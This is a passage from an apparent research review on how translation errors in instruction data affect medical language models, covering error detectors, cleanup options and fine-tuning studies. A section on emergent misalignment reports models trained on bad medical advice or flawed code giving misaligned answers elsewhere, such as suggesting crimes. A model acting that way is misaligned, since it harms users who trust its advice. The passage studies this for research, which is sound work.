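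Most of the alerts on real translations were wrong. Oksanen, who reads Finnish, checked the 20 alerts that the detector raised on 500 unaltered Finnish passages. Only one identified a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". In ten others, the detector treated "tulee", a normal Finnish way to express an obligation, as "should". The remaining nine reported a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same meaning another way.

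However, some alerts that count as false are correct. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* points out that a test with planted errors labels only those errors. A detector that finds another real mistake in the same sentence is therefore penalized for it.

### What a detector does to 50,000 records

Suppose that 2% of 50,000 records have a critical error, and that a detector catches 60% of these and wrongly flags 15% of the good records. On the 1,000 WMT test pairs, 300 of which have an error, such a detector would have an MCC of about 0.46, the same as XLM-R-large, so the assumption is realistic for natural errors. The dataset has 1,000 bad records and 49,000 good ones:

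$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Errors caught} &= 0.60 \times 1{,}000 = 600 \\
\text{Errors missed} &= 1{,}000 - 600 = 400 \\
\text{Good records flagged} &= 0.15 \times 49{,}000 = 7{,}350 \\
\text{All flagged records} &= 600 + 7{,}350 = 7{,}950
\end{aligned}$$

Only about one flag in 13 is correct. The detector is no worse than it was on the WMT data, but errors are much rarer here, so most flags fall on good records. Its MCC on this dataset would be about 0.17.

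The 400 missed errors are unlikely to be a random sample. A detector that always misses a certain kind of unit error will leave every instance of it in the data, so the remaining errors may be a few mistakes repeated many times.

### Deleting, retranslating, editing or reviewing

The developer must now decide what to do with the 7,950 flagged records. Comparing the options requires some further assumptions, and all the numbers in this example are invented. A second translation system repairs 450 of the 600 errors but introduces a new critical error into 2% of the good records it retranslates. Another 5,000 records count as high-risk because their English text gives a dose, a warning or emergency advice, and they contain 300 of the 1,000 errors. People correct every error they read.

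| Action | Records people read | Good records lost or spoiled | Critical errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all flagged records | 0 | 7,350 lost | 400 |
| Retranslate all flagged records | 0 | 147 spoiled | 697 |
| Post-edit all flagged records | 7,950 | 0 | 400 |
| Review the high-risk records only | 5,000 | 0 | 700, none of them high-risk |
| Review the high-risk records and delete flags among the rest | 5,000 | 6,645 lost | 280, none of them high-risk |

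Deleting flagged records takes little effort and cuts the error rate from 2% to just under 1%. The harm depends on which correct records are deleted too. If the detector tends to flag negations and large numbers, deletion will remove correct warnings and doses, and the model will be trained on fewer correct examples of the content where accuracy matters most.

Retranslation keeps the records but can damage good ones, so the developer should compare the old and new versions before choosing. The second version can also help reveal errors in the first. *COMET-poly* (2025) found that COMET detected wrong numbers better when it was also given other translations of the same sentence, because those usually didn't contain the same mistake. Comparison won't help if both versions contain the same error. In the Tigrinya study, neither rewording the English nor translating through Arabic stopped "antibiotics"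 from becoming "insecticide".

Post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine translation, is the most expensive option in the table. Popov and colleagues' translators took about six minutes to mark the errors in one segment. At six minutes a record, post-editing 7,950 records would take 795 hours. Editors also miss errors. The students who corrected DeepL's French medical abstracts mostly left its firmer wording unchanged.

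The developer can select high-risk records for review without the detector, by searching the English text for doses and warnings. The same selection works for every target language. This review leaves more errors in total than deletion does, but fewer where a wrong answer would do the most harm. The Colorado researchers recommend that hospitals do something similar, using automatic scores to choose a model and human oversight for high-risk content.

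Reviewers can save time by looking for repeated mistakes. A reviewer who finds "insecticide" in one Tigrinya record can search the other records for it and correct every instance of the same error, including those the detector missed.

### The US rule on human review

A 2024 US rule requires hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator review some machine translations. Review is required when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to services, when accuracy is essential, or when the source text is complex or technical. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in these programmes, and may have amended it since.

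The rule protects people with limited English who use these services, and it doesn't mention training data. A company that translates medical flashcards to fine-tune a model would normally fall outside it. The rule also fits the model's later answers poorly. If a hospital's chatbot writes an answer directly in Spanish, a translator has no English text to check the answer against, even if the model learned it from a mistranslated record.

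## How a mistranslated record can change what a model learns

Some mistranslated records will get past any practical check and into the training data. A record's effect depends on which part of it is wrong and how many other records have the same error. Researchers have studied this mostly with deliberately wrong answers. In these experiments, models were often little affected by scattered errors but learned consistent ones, sometimes when only a quarter of the data was wrong.

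### Where in the record the error is

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen or aspirin with it can cause serious bleeding. Suppose an English record pairs the question "Which painkillers should not be taken with warfarin?" with the answer "Ibuprofen and aspirin." If the translation drops the "not" from the question, the record recommends a dangerous combination, even though the answer is translated correctly.

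The model learns to give this answer to the altered question, which is close to one patients really ask about what they can safely take with warfarin. If another record has the question intact, the model is trained on the same answer with and without the "not", and so learns that the word makes no difference. Yoon and colleagues already found this weakness in recent models.

A fuller response would have limited the damage. The table shows the four places an error can occur when the English response is "Ibuprofen and aspirin should not be taken with warfarin."

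| Where the error is | Instruction | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Which painkillers should be taken with warfarin? | Ibuprofen and aspirin should not be taken with warfarin. | An odd answer, but a safe one |
| Response only | Which painkillers should not be taken with warfarin? | Ibuprofen and aspirin should be taken with warfarin. | Dangerous advice that clashes with the question |
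| Both, in the same way | Which painkillers should be taken with warfarin? | Ibuprofen and aspirin should be taken with warfarin. | Dangerous advice in a record that looks consistent |
| Both, in different ways | Which painkillers should be taken with warfarin? | Ibuprofen and aspirin need not be taken with warfarin. | A prohibition has become a free choice |

When only the response is mistranslated, the model trains directly on the wrong words, but a reviewer who reads the whole record may notice that the response doesn't fit the instruction. If the instruction contains the same error, only a comparison with the English will reveal it. This happens whenever a term that the translator always gets wrong, such as "antibiotics" rendered as "insecticide", appears in both fields.

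### The share of wrong examples

Suppose that many records lead up to the same word in the same way, and that a share e of them have the same wrong word there. Write q for the probability that the model gives the wrong word, and assume that it gives the rest, 1 − q, to the right one. The average loss on this word is

$$L(q) = -\,e \log q - (1-e)\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

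$$\frac{dL}{dq} = -\frac{e}{q} + \frac{1-e}{1-q} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q = e$$

A model minimizes its average training loss by giving the wrong word a probability equal to its share of the examples. If 2% of the examples are wrong, a model that gives the wrong word a probability of 0.02 has an average loss of 0.10, compared with 0.14 for a model that gives it 0.001.

What users see also depends on how the model picks its words. Greedy decoding always picks the likeliest word, so it hides the error completely if e is below one half and shows it every time if e is above. Sampling picks words at random according to their probabilities, so the error appears at rate e. Developers often sample at a temperature T below 1, which favours likely words. The chance of the wrong word is then

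$$\frac{e^{1/T}}{e^{1/T} + (1-e)^{1/T}}$$

| Share of wrong examples, e | Greedy decoding | Sampling, T = 1 | Sampling, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Never wrong | 2% wrong | 0.04% wrong |
| 30% | Never wrong | 30% wrong | 16% wrong |
| 60% | Always wrong | 60% wrong | 69% wrong |
| 98% | Always wrong | 98% wrong | 99.96% wrong |

A developer who tests a model with greedy decoding but releases it with sampling could miss an error that nearly a third of users would see.

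The e in this calculation is the error share for one word in one context, which can be very different from the error rate of the dataset. If n_k of the N records use term k, and the translator gets the term wrong in a share e_k of them, the overall rate is

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, e_k$$

assuming for simplicity that each record has one such term. Take 50,000 records of which 1,000, or 2%, are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, e is 2% for every term, and greedy decoding hides them all. But if the 1,000 errors come from one term that the translator always gets wrong, e is 100% for that term and zero for the others. The model has no correct example of the term to learn from, and the 49,000 sound records don't help.

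Random errors also tend to differ from one another. Suppose 60% of the examples are wrong, split evenly among four wrong words at 15% each. The right word, at 40%, is still the most likely. The threshold of one half applies only when all the errors use the same wrong word.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out what the model learned before fine-tuning. Its earlier training may have included thousands of correct English pages about warfarin, and fine-tuning on a few bad records, often only one to three times each, may not move it all the way to e. This protection is presumably weaker for words in a language that was rare in the earlier training data. For example, the model may have learned what an antibiotic does but not the Tigrinya word for one.

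The calculation also assumes that the examples are identical, whereas a model has to generalise between records that differ. Correct records about other blood thinners might offset the effect of an incorrect one about warfarin. But a model trained on enough records that have lost a negation might start to drop negations elsewhere. The formula can't predict which effect will be stronger, so this has to be tested in experiments.

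### Random and consistent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch so that earlier knowledge could not affect the comparison. Each maths problem in the training data appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the wrong solutions had random errors, while in others they followed one false rule for each type of problem.

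A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the false solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0%. When they followed a consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8%, slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The model therefore favored correct solutions somewhat when the errors were random, but not when they were consistent. Tests with models of up to 3 billion parameters showed a similar difference. On this dataset, models smaller than 86 million parameters did not favor correct solutions even when the errors were random, although the measure gives values that are too low for models of that size.

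The gap is wider when most of the data is wrong. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, well above its 20% share of the data. When 80% of the solutions followed a false rule, a model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs, and at 60% it did so in 72% of pairs. These two rates use a different measure, but they also differ from what the simple calculation predicts, since a model that matched the frequencies exactly would have preferred the false solution every time.

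In a test that resembles mistranslating a term, Krestnikov altered half of a set of Wikipedia paragraphs so that, for example, every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models then preferred the true version of a new paragraph in only 46–49% of pairs, about chance. If a translator always writes "insecticide" for "antibiotics", training alone gives a model little basis for detecting the error.

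Some consistent errors did less well than others, however. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct version 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception. The exception might matter for translation, where an otherwise correct answer often contains one wrong word.

Some translation errors depend on the surrounding words, so they are predictable but not uniform. For example, a translation system might drop "non-" before some adjectives and keep it before others. Krestnikov tested something similar by using a digit in the problem to determine which wrong answer appeared. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer's share of the probability, measured against all possible wrong answers, fell from 54.9% with random errors to 43.4% with these predictable ones. The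 correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule selected, so the model hadn't simply switched to the false rule.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

Developers of translated datasets usually start from a pretrained model, and several groups have fine-tuned such models on wrong answers. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) fine-tuned models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on data in which they had corrupted 25% to 100% of the responses. They trained some models on responses that belonged to other questions, and other models on responses that contradicted the instructions.

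Average accuracy was still about 80% when a quarter of the responses were mismatched, and it fell gradually to zero as the share rose to 100%. Contradictory responses were easier to learn, and many models followed that pattern when only 25% of the training responses were contradictory, even though, by the simple calculation, greedy decoding would hide the error at that share. A likely reason is that the contradictions had something in common that the models could apply to new questions, while the mismatched responses didn't. A translator that regularly drops "not" also produces contradictions.

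Larger models learned to contradict more readily than smaller ones. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse". If it holds for translated data, fine-tuning a stronger model would not by itself protect against consistent errors.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained a much larger model, GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in one pass. They mixed correct answers with either obviously or subtly wrong ones. An AI judge then graded the resulting models' answers to new questions, and the table shows the share it rated dangerous or harmful.

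| Wrong answers in training | Health, obvious errors | Health, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 7% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 75% | 52% | 20% | 37% | 9% |
| 90% | 73% | 78% | 87% | 76% |

The model gave almost no dangerous answers when at most a quarter of its training answers were wrong, and many when three-quarters were. This looks like a less sharp version of the threshold the calculation predicts at one half. The change also came later than predicted, particularly for subtle errors. Knowledge the model already had would delay it, and so would wrong answers that disagreed with one another.

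Ouyang and colleagues' counts of dangerous answers don't support their conclusion that 10–25% wrong data can make performance and safety deteriorate by an order of magnitude. The share of health answers rated "excellent" did fall, from 92% for the original GPT-4o to 42% after fine-tuning with 10% obvious errors. But it was 44% with 25% errors, so the errors are probably not the main cause. Fine-tuning may have made the answers shorter or plainer. To find out, the researchers would have needed to compare against a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, but they used the original GPT-4o instead.

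The zeros are also less reassuring than they look, because Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0. Greedy decoding of this kind would hide errors with a probability below one half. The results therefore don't measure how often the same models would give a dangerous answer if users got sampled responses.

In an older study, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared errors in the input with errors in the output, which few experiments have done. They trained Llama 2 7B to translate, using either 32 or 1,024 sentence pairs. In some runs they replaced one side of every pair with a machine translation or a crude word-by-word version.

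Faults on the output side did much more damage, sometimes after training on only 32 pairs. A model trained on word-by-word German began to translate other languages word by word. It turned a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying" into "The find I honestly said very annoying". Even if fine-tuning mainly teaches form, a hypothesis that Chen and colleagues discuss, a model can copy a fault as part of that form.

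Faults on the input side did little harm and occasionally helped, but errors in instructions can still be harmful. Garbled input paired with a good translation teaches a model to translate well, whereas the altered warfarin question is clear but paired with the wrong answer.

Zhu and colleagues also found that word-by-word Hausa did less damage than word-by-word German. They think Llama 2 knew too little Hausa to recognise the pattern and copy it. The result shows that faults in Hausa training data spread less to other languages. It doesn't measure the quality of the model's Hausa, because the researchers left Hausa out of the test after finding that the model translated it so poorly.

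### Bad medical advice

Training on wrong answers can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice may suggest crimes to someone who wants to make money quickly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, measured how much bad advice it takes to make a model give misaligned answers on other topics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, then asked it 44 questions unrelated to health. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the advice was wrong. When the training data was computer code, they appeared once 75% of it had security flaws.

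When 5% of the advice in its training data was wrong, the model gave no misaligned answers, but its internal activity had already changed. A feature that the researchers link to morally dubious characters in the model's earlier training text had become more active. Their explanation is that the model learned to represent many kinds of character from that text, and that representing one who gives bad advice helps it predict the bad answers. Training on those answers then strengthens that character, along with the rest of the character's behaviour.

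If this explanation is right, ordinary translation errors should cause less of the effect, because no character would write "5 kilograms" for "5 pounds" in one record and "will" for "may" in the next. Lost negations in safety warnings may be an exception, because they all turn warnings into reckless advice.

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the change with a few hundred correct examples, even when the examples were on another subject. But after training on flawed code, a model retrained on correct health advice was still more likely to write flawed code than one retrained on correct code. Retraining may therefore restore good behaviour in general but leave a specific fault, such as a mistranslated dose.

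Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, compared two ways of cleaning a dataset of 6,849 records of bad medical advice and as many of ordinary chat. After training on the original dataset, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of unrelated questions. Epifano then either deleted some of the bad records or replaced their answers with correct ones, and trained the model again from the start.

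| Change to the bad records | Medical records still wrong | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,849 of 6,849 (100%) | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 5,137 of 5,137 (100%) | 26.8% |
| A quarter corrected | 5,137 of 6,849 (75%) | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 3,424 of 3,424 (100%) | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 3,424 of 6,849 (50%) | 14.1% |

Deletion may have done so little because every medical record that remained was still wrong, so e (middle column) was still 100% for medical advice. Correction lowered e. When Epifano replaced a quarter of the bad records with the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, e was again 75%, and misaligned answers fell to 23.1%. So correct records on the same subject seem to explain part of correction's effect, and correcting the original questions may explain the rest.

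The same pattern appeared in answers to new medical questions. On a 100-point scale, correcting a quarter of the records raised answer quality by 17.3 points, while deleting those records raised it by 4.5. A developer who finds "insecticide" in a translated dataset therefore has reason to restore the right word instead of discarding the records. Deleting some but not all of them would leave the model with only wrong examples of the term.

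The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) also used half bad medical advice and half chat, but found negligible misalignment in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The paper attributes this to the chat data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Epifano used the same proportion of chat from the same collection. Differences between the models or in the training method probably matter too.

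The bad advice also barely showed up in scores on standard medical exams. Epifano's models all scored within one point of the original, although the judged quality of their written answers differed by more than 50 points.

### Medical misinformation in pretraining data

Errors can also enter much earlier, in the text from which a model first learns. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Harmful responses rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to provoke them, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

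That looks like a far smaller dose than in the fine-tuning studies, but here too, a tiny share of the whole dataset can have more than a tiny effect on a narrow subject. In a hypothetical dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If the dataset had only 10 million tokens about the subject of the false text, a tenth of what the model read about that subject would be false.

### From deliberate errors to mistranslations

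These experiments may be a poor guide to the effects of translation errors because they use far more wrong data than a good translation would contain. Most of the fine-tuning studies made at least 10% of the answers wrong, and some made all of them wrong. A current model translating short English sentences into Spanish might mistranslate 1% of records or fewer. If those errors are scattered, the experiments give little reason to expect a visible effect on the model's greedy answers.

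But accidental errors aren't always rare. Nearly every Somali section in the Seattle hospital study had a potentially harmful one. Data written by a model can also be poor. The 2025 paper *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* reports clear factual errors in 11 of 40 answers from a training set written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. An AI judge counted the errors, and because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 43%. Even 16% is within the range that the experiments cover.

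For a systematic error, the overall error rate hardly matters. If every record about antibiotics has the wrong word, experiments with consistently wrong data match the situation more closely than those with a low share of mixed errors. Krestnikov's Wikipedia test is the closest match, though it used small models with no earlier knowledge of France or Japan.

The errors also differ in how much of the response they affect. Bad medical advice is usually wrong throughout, so most of the response pushes the model in the same direction. A mistranslated response may have one wrong word, such as a dose, among a hundred right ones, and the right ones may contradict it. The model could learn the surrounding facts correctly and still repeat the wrong dose. A test for general misbehaviour would not detect this, so the misalignment figures are a poor estimate of the risk from translation even when the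 share of bad records is similar.

The largest gap concerns the warfarin example, in which a correct answer follows a question that has lost its "not". Scaria and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Epifano all changed the responses and kept the instructions intact, so their results can't show what a model learns from such a pair. A researcher could find out by removing the negation from a known share of questions and training otherwise identical models on each version. The test should also vary how much the errors agree with each other. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) has a suitable design for wrong answers, which varies their share in 11 steps from 0% to 100% and uses four levels of agreement among them.

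## What translated instruction data has been shown to do to models

Researchers have trained many models on translated instruction data without deliberately adding errors. The models usually score higher than they did before this training, though they sometimes improve less than models trained on native data. Nobody seems to have checked whether a model trained on a particular mistranslation, such as a dropped "not", repeats it.

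### Native and translated data compared

In 2024, Chen and colleagues published a systematic comparison of native and translated instruction data, and knew of no earlier one. They fine-tuned eight base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions: Llama 2 7B, two sizes of Gemma and five of Qwen 1.5. They trained each model on one language at a time, either Spanish, Russian or Chinese. The native data came from Aya. For the translated data, they translated an equal number of English Aya examples with Google Translate and, separately, with Command R, a language model from Cohere.

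The table gives average scores for the four larger models, calculated from the paper's results. CMMLU and TyDi QA were originally written in the language they test, and the other tests were translated from English.

| Test | Native data | Translated by Command R | Translated by Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU (Chinese exam questions) | 58.0 | 55.8 | 55.3 |
| TyDi QA (Russian questions about articles) | 33.3 | 32.6 | 28.9 |
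| XQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | 29.8 | 22.3 | 21.0 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 49.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| MGSM (school maths) | 33.9 | 32.5 | 34.5 |
| Open questions, marked by GPT-4 Turbo | 3.9 out of 5 | 2.8 out of 5 | 2.8 out of 5 |

Models trained on native data scored higher than those trained on translated data on the Chinese exams, and much higher on XQuAD, where the model has to write out its answer. Scores on MMLU and maths differed little. In Russian, the choice of translator mattered more than whether the data was native, since training on Command R's translations gave scores within a point of those from native data, and higher scores for two of the four models.

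The large gap on open questions depended on the judge and on the source of the questions. When Command R+ scored the same answers, native data was only slightly ahead, and only for the bigger models. On questions that people had written in the target language, native data had no advantage with either judge.

Chen and colleagues also report that the gap grows as models improve, especially on tasks with written answers. Part of that pattern is arithmetic. They correlated the native-data score N with the difference N − T, where T is the translated-data score, so N is on both sides. Even if N and T were unrelated and equally spread out, the correlation would be

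$$\text{corr}(N,\, N-T) = \frac{\text{var}(N)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(N)}\,\sqrt{2\,\text{var}(N)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

### The round-trip experiment

Unlike native data, translated data contains translation faults and covers what English speakers chose to write about. To separate these two differences, Chen and colleagues translated the native Russian and Chinese data into English and back. This round-trip data keeps the native content but has been translated twice.

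On the Chinese exams, all five models tested scored higher when trained on round-trip data than on data translated from English, with both translators. On the Russian test, four of the five scored higher with round-trip data when the translator was Google Translate, but three of the five scored lower when it was Command R. Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge can hurt performance more than translation defects do.

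Their scores also allow a rough estimate of each cost. Write R for the score with round-trip data. N − R is then the cost of two translations. If each translation does half the damage, the costs are

$$\text{defects} = \frac{N-R}{2}, \qquad \text{missing content} = (N-T) - \frac{N-R}{2}$$

| Test and translator | N | R | T | Cost of defects | Cost of missing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, Command R | 58.0 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
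| CMMLU, Google | 58.0 | 57.1 | 55.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| TyDi QA, Command R | 33.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| TyDi QA, Google | 33.3 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 1.1 | 3.4 |

The first, second and fourth rows support the paper's conclusion. The third contradicts it, although the Russian training set had only 423 examples and differences of a point or two could be chance. Defects reduced performance to some degree in every row.

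These results do not establish whether translated data is safe for a medical model. If translation reversed a fact tested by one exam question in 500, the average score would fall by at most 0.2 points, less than the difference between the two translators on the Chinese exams. Aya's volunteers wrote general questions and answers, not dosing instructions. Chen and colleagues did not count types of translation error, and they list linking features of the data to errors on specific test questions as future work.

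One way the researchers tried to close the gap was to cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, to a hundredth of its usual value. The three kinds of data then gave nearly equal scores, even on XQuAD, where each model's scores differed by less than a point. (The paper describes the XQuAD gap as always large, but at the other settings it was large only for some models.) But the gap closed partly because native data stopped helping, since a model that learns less from its training data picks up less of what is useful as well as fewer of the faults. Llama 2's XQuAD score with native data fell from 30.3 to 18.5.

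### Filtering and repairing translations

If translation faults do much harm, removing the worst translations should help. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) tested this at Nvidia with a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*. They translated about 200,000 English records with Google's service and, separately, with Llama 3.1 405B. A second language model then scored each translation for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the researchers kept only those with perfect scores on all five. Another filter checked that the translated response still suited its instruction. They did the same with a second dataset, which teaches a model to prefer better answers, and discarded about half of the translations in total.

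| Translator | Translations kept | Open questions (out of 5) | Maths | Following instructions | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Full marks only | 4.37 | 43.4% | 55.5% | 4.97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All | 4.39 | 44.3% | 57.1% | 4.51 |
| Google | Full marks only | 4.37 | 43.4% | 55.7% | 4.62 |
| Google | All | 4.24 | 43.6% | 58.8% | 5.01 |

Filtering helped on some tests and hurt on others. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that noisy data doesn't necessarily make a model worse. But the unfiltered sets were about twice as large, so the benefit of more data may have hidden the harm from bad translations. Comparing the filtered data with a random sample of the same size would have separated the two effects. A translation could also be discarded for a stiff phrase or a formatting error, so many of the discarded records were probably clumsy but accurate.

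In the same experiments, adding 20,000 of Llama's Hindi translations to the English training data raised the maths score from 30.1% to 38.7%, which shows why developers translate data.

Another approach is to repair the translations. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MIDB*, had language experts correct about 36,800 translated records in 16 languages, which took more than 485 working days. They trained a model to make similar corrections and ran it over translations of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English records that GPT-3.5 had written. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on the unrepaired and repaired translations. In six languages, human reviewers preferred the answers of the model trained on repaired data. Its wins exceeded its losses by 28 to 88 percentage points, depending on the language and test.

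Most of that improvement may not come from fixing translation errors. Only 24.4% of the experts' corrections concerned translation, and that category includes spelling and elegance as well as wrong or missing text. Another 22.9% improved the content, and 52.7% adapted records to local culture and ways of speaking. The reviewers mainly praised the new answers for their detail and structure. *The Art of Asking* (2025) has a similar limitation. It reports much better results from rewritten prompts than from plain translations, but the rewriting also made prompts more natural and more difficult.

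Liu and colleagues give one example of a mistranslated condition in training data. In a record that contained program code, the translator had translated the keyword "if", which could stop the program from compiling. They do not report whether a model trained on this data made the same mistake.

### Medical models trained on translated data

The most detailed medical results are for Arabic. In *Bridging Language Barriers in Healthcare*, Saadi, Raha and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on mixtures of Arabic and English. Qwen2.5-72B translated about 98% of the Arabic text. The team removed translations with leftover English and judged the quality by hand, but describe no check for changed doses or negations. The table shows scores on Arabic versions of four medical tests, before and after training on Arabic data alone. Models labeled "Instruct" had already been trained to follow instructions.

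| Model | PubMedQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | Medical MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B base | 34.4 → 71.2 | 32.2 → 32.2 | 27.3 → 27.5 | 39.8 → 40.4 |
| 8B Instruct | 73.2 → 72.0 | 35.8 → 31.9 | 29.5 → 29.2 | 46.4 → 30.0 |
| 70B base | 51.8 → 76.8 | 41.6 → 51.7 | 48.2 → 53.3 | 55.8 → 67.3 |
| 70B Instruct | 79.4 → 78.2 | 52.2 → 52.8 | 56.6 → 55.8 | 70.0 → 67.1 |

The 70B base model gained on every test, while the Instruct models mostly lost a little. Bad translations probably didn't cause the one large loss, from 46.4 to 30.0. The same model scored 42.1 when Saadi and colleagues replaced a fifth of the Arabic text with English, even though most of its training data was still translated. The 8B base model also trained on the Arabic data without a similar drop.

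One example of Qwen's output in the paper contains an error that these scores could easily hide. In the English, radioactive iodine treatment can lead to decreased thyroid function. The Arabic leaves out the iodine and describes the result as something like "excess deficiency" of the thyroid, which mixes the usual terms for an overactive and an underactive gland. A patient or a model could read the phrase as either condition. Saadi and colleagues don't report whether their models learned such phrases.

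They did measure translation's effect on answers directly, though without any training. They translated the Arabic tests into English with five different systems and gave the translations to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. On MedQA, it answered 78.2% of questions correctly in the original English, 71.3% with Qwen's translations, and only 31.2% with those of Flores-101, a dedicated translation model. In one question, a system translated "cannula", the tube for a blood transfusion, as "bottle", and another turned the unit "gauge" into "qij". Flores-101 translated that question correctly despite its low score, so one good translation is weak evidence that a system's other translations are accurate.

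This experiment shows that mistranslating a question can cause a model to answer it incorrectly. It does not show how the same mistranslation would affect a model if it appeared in one training record among thousands.

Pieri, Mullappilly and colleagues (2024) made more effort to check the data for BiMediX, their Arabic–English medical model. They used ChatGPT to translate 444,995 English records, score each translation from 0 to 100, and revise those with low scores. A medical professional fluent in Arabic reviewed the translations that still scored too low, plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Because ChatGPT scored its own translations, it would probably give a high score to one in which it had mistranslated a term, and only the random sample could then reveal the error.

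BiMediX beat Jais-30B, a general Arabic–English model, by an average of 10 points on Arabic medical tests. Jais had no comparable medical training, so this is weak evidence that the checks helped. Measuring their effect would require training the same model on the translations before and after revision. BiMediX's successor, *BiMediX2*, uses 1.6 million text and image samples. GPT-4o drafted the Arabic and medical experts reviewed it, according to The Decoder's *Researchers develop first AI system for analyzing medical imagery*. The article also reports a 20% improvement over existing systems on Arabic content, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the review either.

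Yang and colleagues trained their GlobMed models on 12 languages, including Japanese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Scores rose by nearly 40% on average over the untuned models, and more than tripled in the best case among the less-resourced languages. A model whose accuracy more than tripled must have started below 34%. At least two medical experts rated each translation in a sample for accuracy, fluency and completeness, but these ratings don't distinguish a lost negation from any other inaccuracy.

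In part of the GlobMed data, the model must decide whether one medical statement follows from another. These records could be unusually sensitive to negation errors. If the translation drops a "not", the right answer may change from "contradicts" to "follows", but the record keeps its old label. Scoring statements with and without a negation separately might therefore reveal drift that an overall average hides.

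The developers of another medical model, Apollo, avoided translation. *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* (2024) explains that they used medical text from each language to respect local beliefs and taboos. *A Survey on Large Language Models with Multilingualism* (2024) reports that Apollo-7B outperformed earlier multilingual medical models with 70 billion parameters. This result can't be credited to native data alone, because the models differed in much more than whether their data was translated.

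In Tetun, fine-tuning on translated data raised Gemma 4 12B's score on the translated exam by almost six points. Compressing the model to fit on cheaper hardware lowered its score by slightly more than that, so the compressed, fine-tuned version did worse than the uncompressed original. De Jesus and Nunes also fine-tuned three Llama models, which scored between 17.6% and 21.8%. Most questions have five options, so guessing would give about 20%. They didn't test the Llama models before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the translated data helped or harmed them.

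### Safety data and classifiers

Developers also translate examples of dangerous requests so that a model learns to refuse them in other languages. Such examples made up about 5% of Paul and colleagues' data. Language models often refuse to translate them, so the researchers found them with a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe and sent them all to Google's service. The most safety-critical records therefore came from the translator that their judge model rated lower. The four Hindi tests in the table above don't measure refusals, so the effect on safety is unknown.

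A translation error in this data can make a dangerous request harmless but keep the refusal, which teaches the model to refuse reasonable questions. An error can also make a harmless request dangerous but keep the helpful answer, and the model then learns to comply with requests it should refuse.

Translation errors can also make labels wrong in a safety classifier's training data. For example, "Never mix bleach with ammonia" is labeled safe. If the translation drops "never" and the label stays the same, the classifier learns to treat an instruction to make a poisonous gas as safe.

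The closest measured case involves models that grade other models' answers. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares grading models trained on fully translated records with grading models trained on records that kept the marking criteria and reference answers in English. On tests that also kept these parts in English, the models trained on partly English records agreed more closely with the reference grades, with a correlation of up to 0.73. Translation errors may have contributed to the difference, but so may the match between training and test data or the models' better command of English.

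### Whether fine-tuning teaches only format

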